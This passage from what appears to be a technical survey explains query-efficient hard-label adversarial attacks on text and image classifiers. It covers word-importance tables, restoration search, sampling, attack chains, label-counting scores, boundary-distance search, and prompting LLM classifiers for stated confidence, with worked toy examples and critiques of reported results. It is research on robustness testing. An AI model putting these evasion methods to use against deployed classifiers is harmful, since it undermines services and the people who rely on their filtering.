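An attack can use fewer queries by finding the words the classifier depends on, as score-based attacks do, and changing only those. Saxena's attack, which came out a few months before the genetic attack, finds them by querying shorter texts. It sends each sentence of a review separately and sorts the sentences by label. It then adds sentences with the review's original label to the group with the opposite label, first one at a time and then in larger combinations. A sentence that can restore the original label by itself ranks as most important.

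These mixed groups also help with choosing synonyms. A group that barely keeps the original label is close to the boundary, so one replacement is more likely to flip it. The attack ranks synonyms that flip the whole review first, then those that flip the sentence containing them, then those that flip a mixed group. Once the review flips, the attack undoes unnecessary replacements.

Saxena reports that the attack lowered the accuracy of every model tested by more than 50 percentage points and changed about 3% of the words on IMDB. The method assumes that the sentences' contributions add up, which is true of the weights in the toy classifier but only roughly true of a neural network. The number of combinations can double with each added sentence, and a one-sentence text has no smaller parts to query.

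TextHacker instead learns from the queries it makes while improving an adversarial text. It keeps a table with one weight for each word and each of its four nearest synonyms, all starting at zero. Whenever it swaps one word for another in an adversarial text, it updates the table according to the reply:

| Label after the swap | Word put in | Word taken out | Total for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
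| still wrong | +r | −2r | falls by r |
| correct again | −r | +2r | rises by r |

The reward r is 0.5. A high weight for a word means the word helps keep the label wrong, and a high total for a position means the attack depends on the change made there.

In the toy run, restoring "film" left the label wrong. The weight of "film" rises to 0.5, that of "picture" falls to −1, and the position's total becomes −0.5. Restoring "warm" made the label correct again, so "warm" falls to −0.5, "mild" rises to 1, and the total becomes 0.5. The same happens with "funny" and "comical". To choose which replaced word to change next, the attack gives position i a probability proportional to

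1 − σ(Wᵢ), where Wᵢ is the position's total and σ is the function that turns z into a probability in the toy classifier

If another altered text in the attack's working set still has all three replacements, the attack would now pick the position of "picture" with probability 0.45 and each of the other two with probability 0.27. The function σ flattens large differences between totals, so no position drops out of the search. The signal is coarse because TextHacker may change up to five words at once and then gives each of them the reward from a single reply.

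Yu and colleagues use the table in a search that works on four texts at a time, improving each with up to eight local changes and mixing pairs to escape local optima. With 2,000 queries per IMDB review and a limit of 25% on changed words, the search fooled BERT on 81.5% of reviews and changed 3.4% of the words. Without the table, it fooled BERT on 79.6% but changed 6.2% of the words. The learned weights therefore mainly improve the quality of the text, as expected from the two-stage structure of these attacks.

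Under the same limits, the genetic attack of Maheshwary and colleagues succeeded on 77.0% of reviews and changed 4.8% of the words, but its texts were more similar to the originals than TextHacker's (0.849 compared with 0.823). TextHacker's fitness function counts unchanged words and ignores sentence similarity, which makes it faster but lets it accept replacements that fit the meaning less well.

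### Restoring words in a better order

Each restored word changes how much the others would add to the similarity, so HQA-Attack, by Liu and colleagues, ranks the possible restorations again after each restoration. The genetic attack ranks them once and then follows that order. In each round, HQA-Attack first tests the word that would add the most similarity, then moves down the list until it finds one that leaves the label wrong, and restores it. The toy run follows this procedure if "film" ranks first.

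Ranking the words requires no queries, but each test requires one. Restoring m words takes about m queries if the first word on each list works, and up to m(m + 1)/2 if only the last one does. For 40 words, that is between 40 and 820 queries. It can be worth retesting a word that failed, because its effect on a neural network's output may differ once other words have changed.

Some words have to stay replaced, and for these HQA-Attack looks for better synonyms without testing all 50. It picks the positions in a random order that favours replacements whose word vectors are already close to the original word. For each position, it then takes three steps:

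1. It draws five synonyms at random and keeps the one that gives the most similar text while leaving the label wrong. The paper calls this the *transition word*.
2. It draws five synonyms of the transition word and measures how similar the text would be to the original with each of them. This needs no queries.
3. It combines the results into a direction in the space of word vectors and looks for a synonym of the original word that lies in that direction from the transition word and keeps the label wrong.

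The direction is a weighted sum,

u = Σⱼ αⱼ (vⱼ − v̄), with αⱼ = (sⱼ − s̄) / Σₗ |sₗ − s̄|

where v̄ and s̄ are the vector of the transition word and the similarity it gives, and vⱼ and sⱼ are the same quantities for the j-th sampled synonym. Suppose the transition word gives a similarity of 0.80 and two sampled synonyms give 0.86 and 0.78. The differences are 0.06 and −0.02, so the weights are 0.75 and −0.25. The direction points towards the better synonym and away from the worse one.

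This resembles the gradient estimate in ZOO, but estimates the slope of the similarity, which the attacker can compute without querying the target model. Other hard-label attacks, such as TextHoaxer and LeapAttack, use queries to estimate a gradient from the labels.

With 1,000 queries per text, HQA-Attack changed 3.6% of the words in IMDB reviews to fool BERT, compared with 5.6% for the genetic attack. On AG News, a collection of news items on four topics, HQA-Attack changed 11.0% of the words, compared with 17.8% for the genetic attack, and achieved higher similarity (0.738 compared with 0.605).

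In tests on a convolutional network, most of the improvement came from restoring original words that had been replaced unnecessarily, as with the genetic attack. After the random start, the IMDB texts had 31.0% of their words changed. Restoration followed by random choices of synonym reduced this to 3.9%, and the guided choice of synonym lowered it only slightly further, to 3.3%. Without restoration, the figure was still 17.2%. The guided choice helped more on AG News, where it reduced the share of changed words from 11.3% to 8.8%.

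### Sampling instead of greedy search

All these attacks narrow the set of changed positions as they go. Guo and colleagues argue that once the search has restored an original word, it may never reach a better combination that needs that word changed. Their attack, LBA, draws candidates from a probability distribution meant to favour good adversarial texts and updates the distribution as replies come in. The method follows Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard way to draw from a distribution by proposing small random moves and accepting some of them.

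LBA starts with the usual random replacements and restores some words. It then repeatedly changes one randomly chosen position in the current text x*, from among those that the starting text had altered, to a random synonym. Before it sends the new text x′ to the target model, it computes an acceptance rate:

α = min{1, [π(x′) · g(x* | x′)] / [π(x*) · g(x′ | x*)]}

The function π(x′) = A(x′) · Q(x′, x) estimates how good a candidate is. A turns the flip count f(j) of the chosen position j into a measure of its importance:

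A(x′) = e^f(j) / Σₜ e^f(t)

Q combines four measures of quality: the reduction in changed words (weight 0.50), sentence similarity (0.25), a check for new grammatical errors (0.15), and perplexity (0.10), which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability. As printed, the perplexity term would reward less fluent texts. This is probably an error in the formula, since the reported texts are more fluent than those of the other hard-label attacks.

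LBA draws a random number between 0 and a constant β and accepts the candidate if α is larger than that number. If β is 1, the acceptance probability is α, as in the standard method, but the paper gives no value for β. LBA queries the target model only with accepted candidates. An accepted candidate becomes the new current text even if the target labels it correctly, so the search can pass through texts that the earlier attacks would discard. If the label is wrong, LBA also tries to restore more words.

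Suppose two texts are equally similar to the original, so the g terms cancel. The position changed in the candidate has a count of 2, the position last changed in the current text has a count of 3, and the candidate's quality is 10% higher. Then α = e^(−1) × 1.1 ≈ 0.40. If the counts were swapped, α would be 1. Each extra flip multiplies the ratio by e, so after a few replies the counts can easily outweigh Q.

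In standard Metropolis–Hastings sampling, g(x′ | x*) is the probability of proposing x′ from x*, and the g terms correct for moves that are more likely to be proposed in one direction than the other. LBA proposes moves at random but computes g from sentence similarity, and its π changes during the attack. The standard method's guarantee of converging to the right distribution therefore doesn't automatically apply to LBA, so the evidence for it is experimental.

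Those results cover very small budgets, which include the queries for the random start. The table gives the share of words changed in attacks on BERT:

| Method | MR, 50 queries | MR, 150 queries | IMDB, 400 queries | IMDB, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 31.0% | 24.1% | 22.9% | 18.8% |
| HQA-Attack | 25.2% | 14.4% | 17.9% | 10.1% |
| LBA | 14.0% | 12.1% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| Success rate, all three | 90.7% | 94.6% | 87.3% | 93.3% |

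On short reviews, HQA-Attack nearly catches up with LBA once it has 150 queries. On IMDB, LBA with 400 queries changes fewer words than either of the other methods with 1,000. All the methods have the same success rate because they share the random start, which can fail. Against GPT-4o, it flipped the label of only 71.7% of the short reviews within 50 queries and 50.7% of Yelp reviews within 200.

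The 10.1% for HQA-Attack on IMDB is almost three times the 3.6% that its own paper reports with the same nominal budget. The two papers used different versions of BERT and different samples of reviews, and the random start succeeded less often in the newer tests, so the target was probably harder to fool. LBA did better than HQA-Attack in the newer tests, but its 3.7% is no better than the 3.6% in HQA-Attack's own paper.

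A test on the short reviews separates the two parts of π. With quality alone, 21.8% of accepted candidates flipped the label. Adding the counts raised this to 28.8% and lowered the share of changed words from 16.6% to 14.0%. The paper says this test allowed 100 queries, but the figures for the full method match those it reports elsewhere for 50 queries. If the reduced versions did have 100 queries, the comparison understates the benefit of combining the two parts.

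### Why chain several attackers

Under a strict limit on quality, a random start is rarely good enough to count as a success. In *OASIS*, Chen and colleagues accept an adversarial text only if it changes at most 10% of the words, has a similarity of at least 0.9 and takes no more than 1,000 queries to find. Under these rules, different attacks succeed on different texts, since each follows its own path through the possible replacements. An attacker who runs several in turn can therefore succeed on texts that a single attack would miss.

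OASIS runs three attacks in a fixed order with one shared query budget. Each attack starts from the original text and uses the queries left by the earlier ones. The chain stops at the first text that meets all the limits. A later attack can therefore help only if the earlier ones fail before using up the budget, so the order matters as well as the choice of attacks.

To choose a chain, the method tests candidates on 100 short film reviews with a BERT model that the attacker owns. It uses a genetic algorithm to search for chains with a high success rate and few changed words, then picks a compromise between the two. Seven attacks allow only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 ordered chains of three, although the paper calls testing every chain impractical. The genetic algorithm runs ten generations of 30 chains, so it could perform more than 210 evaluations unless it skips the many repeats. The selected chain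 runs HQA-Attack first, then VIWHard, which uses a surrogate model to find important words, and finally TextHacker.

Chen and colleagues then used this chain unchanged on other datasets and models. Each cell below gives the chain's success rate, then the success rate of the best single attack among the seven. SST-2 is another set of short film reviews, the Yahoo texts are questions and answers on ten topics, and Qwen2.5 is a large language model tested with and without extra training for the task.

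| Target model | SST-2 | AG News | Yahoo | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 52.3% / 36.5% | 60.3% / 59.1% | 79.8% / 76.1% | 85.2% / 81.4% |
| Recurrent network | 38.7% / 29.6% | 42.5% / 42.2% | 66.1% / 62.2% | 89.3% / 81.4% |
| DistilBERT | 44.8% / 43.8% | 36.8% / 32.5% | 61.2% / 55.6% | 75.1% / 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5, no extra training | 48.7% / 47.2% | 60.4% / 53.6% | 51.5% / 49.4% | 40.1% / 38.3% |
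| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 42.0% / 37.5% | 41.2% / 40.4% | 56.5% / 55.8% | 64.2% / 61.3% |

The chain succeeded more often in all 20 cases, by 0.3 to 15.8 percentage points, with a median of 3.3. The extra successes sometimes needed larger changes. On Yahoo texts with the fine-tuned Qwen2.5, the chain changed 4.4% of the words on average, compared with 2.4% for HQA-Attack alone.

Which attacks are chained together seems to matter more than how strong each one is individually. HQA-Attack, TextHoaxer and SSPAttack did best on their own in the local test. Chained together against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5, they reached 40.1% on SST-2 and 49.5% on Yahoo, below the selected chain on both datasets. The three tended to succeed on the same reviews, so the second and third added little.

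On Yahoo, a chain that begins with HQA-Attack and gives it the full budget succeeded less often than HQA-Attack alone (49.5% compared with 55.8%). This is hard to explain, because the chain should succeed at least about as often. Something other than the choice of chain must have moved the results by about six points, so the gains of one or two points in the table are weak evidence.

The evidence is better that a chain helps an attacker who doesn't know in advance which method suits the target. HQA-Attack is the strongest single attack on the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 for all four datasets, but on the version without fine-tuning it succeeded on only 18.5% of SST-2 reviews. The chain, which also begins with HQA-Attack, succeeded on 48.7% of them.

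## Recovering a graded signal from labels

An attacker who sees only labels can still query many inputs and combine the returned labels into a number. TextHacker's weights and LBA's flip counts are examples. If attackers could get such a number for any text with few queries, hard-label access would be nearly equivalent to score-based access. The difference between them depends on how many queries the number requires and how closely it follows the score it replaces.

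### Counting labels under random noise

In the label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues, the attacker makes many copies of an image, adds small random noise to each, and counts how often the model returns the wanted class. The substitute score is

S(x) = E[R(x + δ)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ R(x + δᵢ)

where δ is the noise and R measures how high the wanted class ranks in the reply. When the reply contains only the top label, R can be 1 for the wanted class and 0 for any other, so S is the share of noisy copies that get the wanted label. An image well inside the wanted region has a score near 1, and an image on the boundary has a score of about 0.5.

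The label-only attack uses 50 noisy copies for each score and 50 scores for each gradient estimate. Each estimate therefore takes 2,500 queries, compared with 50 for an attacker who sees the top label's probability. This 50-fold difference explains nearly all of the 54-fold rise in median queries when the reply omits that probability. If gradient estimates account for most of the queries, both attacks took about 1,000 steps.

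The score is also noisy. A share p estimated from n replies has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.07 for p = 0.5 and n = 50. Halving the error takes four times as many queries. To separate a share of 0.50 from one of 0.51 by two standard errors, an attacker would need about 20,000 replies for each input. If the noise added to the copies is too small to reach the boundary, every copy gets the same label and the score is flat. Ilyas and colleagues avoid this by starting from an image of the target class and moving towards the original only as far as the image keeps that label, so the search stays close to the boundary.

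### Keeping some words and masking the rest

Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, count labels in a similar way to find the words a text classifier relies on. For a set S of words from the text x, they define the *retention precision*

p_S = E_{z∼D(z|S)}[1(f(x) = f(z))]

Here f returns the predicted label, and z is a copy of x with some of the words outside S replaced at random by an unknown-word marker. The indicator 1(·) is 1 if z has the same label as x and 0 otherwise, so p_S is the probability that the label stays the same when the attacker keeps the words in S.

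Suppose the marker has weight 0 in the toy classifier and replaces each of "warm", "funny" and "film" with probability 1/2, unless S contains the word:

| Words kept | Masked versions with the label "positive" | p_S |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
| "film" | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| "warm" | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| "funny" | 4 of 4 | 1 |

Deleting any single word didn't change this text's label, but deleting several at random showed that "warm" and "funny" matter and "film" doesn't. Labels give a coarser ranking than scores, which also show that "funny" matters more than "warm".

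PivotAttack looks for the smallest set of words whose retention precision exceeds a threshold τ. It starts with an empty set and keeps adding the word that gives the highest estimated precision until the set passes the threshold. To use fewer queries, it treats the choice of word as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines. Each candidate set is a machine, and each pull is one query with a random masked copy.

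The attack uses a bandit algorithm called KL-LUCB, which maintains an upper and a lower confidence bound for each candidate. In every round it samples the two candidates most likely to be on the wrong side of the threshold τ, which are the one above τ with the lowest lower bound and the one below τ with the highest upper bound. Sampling stops once the bounds are far enough apart, within a tolerance ε. The attack then replaces the words in the chosen set with synonyms.

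Replacing the words in a pivot set doesn't always flip the label. In the toy example, keeping "warm" is enough to preserve the label, so {"warm"} qualifies as a pivot set. But replacing "warm" with "mild" doesn't flip the label, because "funny" is also enough to preserve it. In such cases, PivotAttack moves on to the next-ranked words if it has queries left.

The statistical guarantee, that the chosen set's retention precision is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, is weak at the published settings. With δ = 0.85 and ε = 0.9, the attacker has at least a 15% chance of finding a set within 0.9 of the best, which almost any set would satisfy. The same δ makes the lower bound in a preliminary check too high. Before searching for a set, the attack masks random words in five copies and stops if the label seems too stable. When all five copies keep their label, the lower bound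 on the true share that would keep it is 0.97. With the more usual δ = 0.05, the bound would be 0.55. The bandit is therefore better understood as a rule of thumb for allocating queries.

Estimation takes up to 80 of the 100 queries allowed in the main tests. Against a recurrent network, PivotAttack succeeded on 50.6% of MR film reviews and 16.8% of Yelp reviews, while the best of seven other hard-label attacks reached 48.3% and 14.5%. When Liang and colleagues chose the pivot words at random, the rates fell to 46.0% and 13.7%, so the estimated signal adds three to five percentage points. PivotAttack also relaxes its limit on changed words while it has queries left. With the limit fixed at 10%, it reached 47.2% and 14.4%, slightly below the best competitor on both datasets, so its lead depends on the flexible limit as well as on the words it picks.

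### Measuring the distance to the boundary

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, replaced the label with a distance. They pointed out that running a white-box attack on labels means minimising a step function, which is flat except where it jumps. Their alternative measures how far the input must move in a direction θ before the label changes:

g(θ) = min{λ > 0 : F(x + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ F(x)}

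The attacker then looks for the direction with the smallest g. Because g usually changes gradually with direction, the attacker can minimise it with zeroth-order methods like the one in ZOO. Cheng and colleagues also used this approach to attack gradient-boosted decision trees, models whose output changes in jumps.

To see the search at work, suppose the toy classifier accepted inputs between and beyond the actual words. Let a measure movement from "warm" towards "mild" and b movement from "funny" towards "comical", so that a = 1 is "mild" and b = 1 is "comical". The sum is then

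z = 2.0 − 0.9a − 1.2b

Moving along b alone, the attacker first finds a point with the other label and then keeps halving the interval:

| Query | b | Label | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | negative | 0 and 2 |
| 2 | 1 | positive | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | positive | 1.5 and 2 |
| 4 | 1.75 | negative | 1.5 and 1.75 |
| 5 | 1.625 | positive | 1.625 and 1.75 |
| 6 | 1.6875 | negative | 1.625 and 1.6875 |

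The true distance is 2.0/1.2 ≈ 1.667. After 12 queries, the interval is less than 0.001 wide. Estimating a share near 0.5 with a standard error of 0.001 would take 250,000 queries. Binary search needs far fewer queries because the attacker can't predict the next label, so each reply gives close to one bit of information.

The distance to the boundary is 2.22 along a alone. The nearest boundary point is 1.33 away, in the direction (0.6, 0.8), which changes both words but changes "funny" somewhat more. An attacker could find that direction by measuring g for many slightly different directions, using about a dozen queries for each.

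*Sign-OPT* (2019) reduces each comparison to one query by checking only whether g rises or falls. Suppose the attacker knows that g is 1.347 in the direction (1, 1) and queries the point at the same distance in the direction (0.6, 0.8). At that point, z = −0.02 and the label is "negative", so the boundary must be closer in the new direction. The paper reports that this reduced queries by a factor of 5 to 10 across models and datasets. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) builds on this approach and proposes a way to reach a good direction in fewer steps.

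An attacker can't recover the confidence itself from these distances. If the toy classifier's weights and bias were all ten times as large, every label and every distance would stay the same, but the probability for the original text would rise from 0.881 to almost 1. The attacker can still rank the words, because the ratio of 2.22 to 1.67 shows that replacing "funny" moves z 4/3 times as far as replacing "warm".

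The method can fail when the boundary is irregular. If a line crosses it several times, binary search finds one crossing, but not necessarily the nearest. If the line never crosses it, there is no distance to measure.

### Estimating the gradient at the boundary

Once an attacker has a point on the boundary, they can also estimate which way the boundary faces. HopSkipJump, an attack on image classifiers from 2020, does this by taking small random steps from that point and averaging them according to the replies. In the form used by Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, the estimate is essentially

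n ≈ (1/N) Σₖ φ(x_b + σuₖ) · uₖ

where x_b is the boundary point, uₖ is a random direction and σ sets the size of the step. The function φ returns +1 if the step produces a successful adversarial example and −1 if it doesn't.

In the toy example, the attacker could start from a = 0, b = 1.667 and take one step each way along a and b. Steps that increase a or b give "negative" and count as +1, while the opposite steps give "positive" and count as −1. The average of the steps, weighted by these values, points in the direction (1, 1), while the true direction is (0.6, 0.8). With many normally distributed random steps instead of these four, the average would approach the true direction, because the toy boundary is flat. Each step uses one query.

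With hundreds of thousands of pixel values, however, a random step has only a tiny component in the useful direction, so the average needs many samples. Khine and colleagues therefore search in a compressed space. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images, turns the original image into a short vector. Starting from that vector, the attack uses binary search along a random direction to find a boundary point, estimates the gradient there, and follows a semicircular path to a closer boundary point. It repeats these steps until it reaches its limit.

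A rebuilt image is usually blurrier than the original. The attack therefore rebuilds one image from the altered vector and one from the unaltered vector, then adds the difference between the two images to the original photograph. Most of the reconstruction errors cancel out.

Khine and colleagues compared the altered images with the originals using SSIM, a structural similarity score that is 1 for identical images. Against a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet, their attack reached an average SSIM of 0.977 after 1,000 queries when any wrong label counted as success, compared with 0.546 for HopSkipJump. After 10,000 queries the gap was much smaller, at 0.997 against 0.936. Forcing a particular wrong label was harder, with scores of 0.701 and 0.449 after 1,000 queries.

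A second measure, LPIPS, uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look, with 0 for identical images. The paper's abstract gives values below 0.01 after 5,000 queries, but the results for the untargeted attack range from 0.010 to 0.019. The improvement over older methods is still large, though it depends partly on the autoencoder, which must be trained on suitable images before the attack.

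### Moving the method to word vectors

Text cannot be changed in arbitrarily small steps. In the toy example, only four combinations of a and b correspond to real texts. From "a mild and comical film", where z = −0.1, the nearest alternatives have z = 0.8 and 1.1. An attacker can calculate a useful direction in a space of word vectors, but then has to choose an actual word, whose vector may be far from the point they wanted.

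TextHoaxer (2022), like most hard-label attacks, starts with a misclassified text. According to Formento and colleagues, it represents the difference between the original and altered word vectors as a *perturbation matrix*, then optimises this matrix to make the text more similar to the original. One constraint keeps each replacement close to the original word, and another keeps the number of replacements low. In their review of earlier work, Liang and colleagues also say that TextHoaxer optimises in a continuous space, which agrees with Formento and colleagues' description, but in their appendix they call it a greedy method that tests word positions with a few queries.

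LeapAttack, also from 2022, is closer to boundary gradient estimation. According to Liang and colleagues, it tests changes near the boundary, estimates a gradient-like direction from the differences in the replies, and uses that direction to choose which positions to change and which synonyms to use.

*Label Forensics* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) aims to find out what the labels of an undocumented classifier mean. It gets around the lack of small steps in text by adding noise to a sentence's embedding and using a decoder to turn the result back into a sentence, so every query is a complete text. A binary search then finds the *sampling radius*, the largest amount of noise at which the classifier still gives the original label with a set probability, such as 0.7. Each step of the search takes several queries, to estimate the share of noisy sentences that keep the label. A large radius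 indicates that the sentence lies well inside the region for its label. The radius would be less useful to an attacker, because the decoder may change the sentence's meaning along with its wording.

### Fitting a local model to the labels

LimeAttack (2024) builds a small surrogate for each text using LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions. LIME queries the target model with altered versions of the text and fits a linear model to the replies. The attack ranks the words by their weights in the linear model, then runs a beam search, which develops several altered texts in parallel.

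An ordinary linear fit to all eight masked versions of the toy text gives "warm" and "funny" a weight of 0.5 each and "film" a weight of 0. The true weights are 1.0, 1.5 and 0.2. Like retention precision, the linear surrogate identifies the two important words but can't order them, because both methods work from the same eight labels. But a linear surrogate adds up the effects of single words, while PivotAttack can test how stable the label is when several words are kept together.

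Liang and colleagues tested seven attacks relevant to this comparison against BERT with 100 queries per text. The table gives their success rates:

| Attack | What guides it | MR | SST-2 | Yahoo | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PivotAttack | share of labels that survive masking | 47.5% | 30.6% | 39.7% | 15.5% | 9.7% |
| LimeAttack | local linear model | 40.1% | 27.2% | 36.6% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
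| HyGloadAttack | gradient search in word vectors, random starts | 41.3% | 25.0% | 36.0% | 16.3% | 9.7% |
| LeapAttack | gradient estimated near the boundary | 37.6% | 22.5% | 32.2% | 12.0% | 6.1% |
| TextHoaxer | optimised perturbation matrix | 37.0% | 18.7% | 29.6% | 11.1% | 5.8% |
| TextHacker | table of past flips | 38.5% | 19.2% | 34.6% | 14.8% | 7.4% |
| Genetic attack | similarity to the original | 36.6% | 17.8% | 35.0% | 13.7% | 6.4% |

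Even the genetic attack, which doesn't estimate the classifier's confidence, outperformed LeapAttack and TextHoaxer on the three datasets with longer texts. The latter two start from a heavily altered text and need queries to restore it, so a limit of 100 queries disadvantages them. HyGloadAttack did much better with a related approach, which suggests that the starting text and how the attack explores alternatives matter as much as the gradient.

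All the methods performed poorly on Yelp, where the average review in these tests has 133 words. At that length, a local linear model has more weights than the attacker has queries, so the labels can't determine them all. The labels also give a surrogate no information about which words matter if none of the masked texts changes the label. In an example from Liang and colleagues, LimeAttack ranked "even" and "it" as the most important words in a favourable film review, while PivotAttack chose "hard" and "resist".

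A surrogate trained in advance removes the need to fit a new model for every input. Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024), in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, used one to guide a hard-label attack on image classifiers. They report a success rate about five times that of the methods they compared it with, especially at budgets of 100 and 250 queries. As in any transfer attack, the surrogate helps only if its mistakes resemble the target's.

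### Asking the model for its confidence

When a service uses a large language model as a classifier, an attacker who controls the prompt can ask the model to rate its confidence as well as give a label. Formento and colleagues send two prompts for each version of a text. In the first, they ask for 20 guesses at the label for SST-2 and AG News, and six for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts to answer. In the second, they ask the model to rate its confidence in each guess on a five-step scale from "Lowest" to "Highest".

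The attack converts the ratings into 1 to 5 points and adds them to a total α_c for each class c. It uses these totals as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities. The mean of the distribution serves as the score:

μ_c = α_c / Σⱼ αⱼ

In a simplified case, each class starts with one point and the model makes three guesses: "positive" with the rating "Highest", "positive" with "High", and "negative" with "Low". The totals are 1 + 5 + 4 = 10 for "positive" and 1 + 2 = 3 for "negative", so the score for "positive" is 10/13, or about 0.77. If a word swap raises the rating of the third guess to "High", the score falls to 10/15, or about 0.67. The predicted label hasn't changed, but the attacker can tell from the lower score that the swap helped.

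The rest of the attack is a greedy search much like TextFooler's replacement step. It picks up to five words at random, tries synonyms for each, and keeps those that lower the score of the correct label. In one example from the paper, the score for "negative" rose from 0.13 to 0.33 after one replacement and to 0.78 after a second, which flipped the label.

This works only if the model's stated confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. Formento and colleagues tested this on 500 examples per dataset by measuring the *expected calibration error*. They sorted predictions into ten groups by confidence, then averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. For Llama 3 8B, the error was 0.126 on SST-2, 0.138 on AG News and 0.049 on StrategyQA. For Mistral 7B, it was between 0.122 and 0.154.

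The attack only checks whether the score has gone down, so an attacker needs scores in the right order more than accurate probabilities. Formento and colleagues also report the AUROC, which for two classes is the probability that a random example of one class gets a higher score than a random example of the other. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Llama 3's AUROC was 0.970 on SST-2 but only 0.661 on StrategyQA, where its calibration looked best. AUROC compares scores across different texts, while the attack depends on how the score responds to small changes in the same text, so the attack's success rates are more direct evidence.

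The main comparison was with SSPAttack, which restores and refines a heavily altered text much as HQA-Attack does. Each cell below gives the figure for the attack based on stated confidence, then the figure for SSPAttack.

| Model and dataset | Success rate | Queries, successful attacks | Queries, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, SST-2 | 19.7% / 9.7% | 25.6 / 83.0 | 21.8 / 11.1 |
| Llama 3, AG News | 30.7% / 26.7% | 42.4 / 152.9 | 42.9 / 43.5 |
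| Llama 3, StrategyQA | 45.7% / 29.7% | 11.0 / 19.8 | 8.5 / 8.0 |
| Mistral, SST-2 | 17.9% / 14.1% | 24.5 / 73.5 | 23.3 / 13.3 |
| Mistral, AG News | 38.3% / 20.0% | 42.7 / 158.7 | 42.8 / 34.8 |
| Mistral, StrategyQA | 39.3% / 31.0% | 11.4 / 21.3 | 8.7 / 8.7 |

Asking for confidence produced more successes in every case. Successful attacks also used far fewer queries, but the average query counts over all attempts were higher than SSPAttack's in three cases and about the same in the others. SSPAttack has nothing to refine if its random replacements fail to flip the label, so its failed attempts can use few queries.

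The query counts also appear to treat the two prompts as one query. In a test with five words and one synonym for each, the attack averaged 5.7 queries on AG News, although sending two prompts for each version could require up to twelve prompts. A hard-label attack needs only the first prompt. If each prompt counted as a query, the confidence-based attack would use about twice as many queries as the table shows, and its advantage on successful StrategyQA attacks would disappear.

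The method also worked on GPT-4o, though less often. With similar settings, it succeeded on 14.6% of SST-2 texts, compared with 5.3% for SSPAttack. A stronger version that ranked words first and tried more synonyms reached 28.4% but used an average of 108 queries on its successful attacks.

An attacker could instead get a score by repeating the same prompt at a setting that makes the model's answers vary, then counting how often each answer appears. When Formento and colleagues tried this, the scores separated the classes about as well and were better calibrated on SST-2 and AG News, but each version of a text took 20 calls. Repetition adds no information if the model always gives the same answer.

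Attack success also depends on how much detail the reply gives. When Formento and colleagues asked Llama 3 for one guess and a numerical confidence between 0 and 1, success on StrategyQA dropped from 45.7% to 25.9%. They attribute the drop to a weaker signal with fewer distinct levels, so more word swaps have no visible effect.

An attacker can ask for stated confidence directly, while the other signals have to be reconstructed from labels. Once the reply includes a confidence rating, the attacker has score-based access in practice, even if the service never exposes its internal probabilities. This attack requires control over the prompt. If a service inserts the text into a fixed prompt and returns only a permitted label, the attacker can't ask for a confidence rating and has to go back to counting labels or measuring distances.

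## Score-based and hard-label attacks compared at equal cost

Several papers report that hard-label attacks succeed more often than score-based attacks, even though a hard-label attacker sees less of the model's output and has to use queries to make up for it. Maheshwary and colleagues compared their hard-label genetic attack with the score-based TextFooler. Against BERT on IMDB reviews, their attack reduced accuracy to 1.1% and changed 3.13% of the words, while TextFooler reduced accuracy to 13.6% and changed 6.10%.

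An attacker can always ignore scores, so having them can't be a handicap. The explanation must lie in the particular algorithms or in how the papers tested them.

### A comparison without a query count

Maheshwary and colleagues report no query counts and set no query budget, so their comparison does not control for the number of queries each attack used. They take their TextFooler figures from Jin and colleagues, who report an average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review. The genetic attack may mutate each replaced position up to 25 times, and one mutation can take 51 queries. An average review has about 13 replaced words when the genetic search begins, so the mutations alone could take 13 × 25 × 51 ≈ 16,600 queries. Most reviews probably needed far fewer, but the genetic attack could have used many times as many queries as TextFooler.

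The two attacks also differed in which texts they accepted, because TextFooler requires a minimum similarity and the genetic attack doesn't. This difference is large enough to explain the gap on MR, where the genetic attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 7.4% and TextFooler reduced it to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues switched off their similarity check, TextFooler reduced accuracy to 6.2%.

The genetic attack's advantage was also less consistent than the paper claims. TextFooler left the model with lower accuracy in four of the paper's 24 comparisons, although the paper says that the genetic attack lowered after-attack accuracy by at least 32% relative to TextFooler on every dataset and model. Against BERT on IMDB, the score-based particle-swarm attack did almost as well as the genetic attack, succeeding on 98.7% of reviews and changing 3.69% of the words, compared with 98.9% and 3.13% for the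 genetic attack.

### The same number of queries

Guo and colleagues, who developed LBA, compared the attacks under fixed query budgets. They set the budgets around TextFooler's average query count, which is 110 on MR, and counted every query, including those the hard-label attacks use for their random start. The table gives success rates against BERT. TextBugger, from 2018, is a second score-based attack.

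| Dataset | Average words | Query budget | TextBugger | TextFooler | Hard-label attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 50 | 32.57% | 13.69% | 90.66% |
| MR | 20 | 100 | 58.92% | 51.87% | 93.57% |
| MR | 20 | 150 | 63.28% | 73.24% | 94.61% |
| AG News | 43 | 100 | 23.94% | 16.10% | 77.97% |
| AG News | 43 | 300 | 56.78% | 55.93% | 87.71% |
| Yelp | 152 | 200 | 38.40% | 32.24% | 97.13% |
| Yelp | 152 | 600 | 76.39% | 80.08% | 99.59% |
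| IMDB | 215 | 400 | 44.78% | 40.30% | 87.31% |
| IMDB | 215 | 1,000 | 76.12% | 75.00% | 93.28% |

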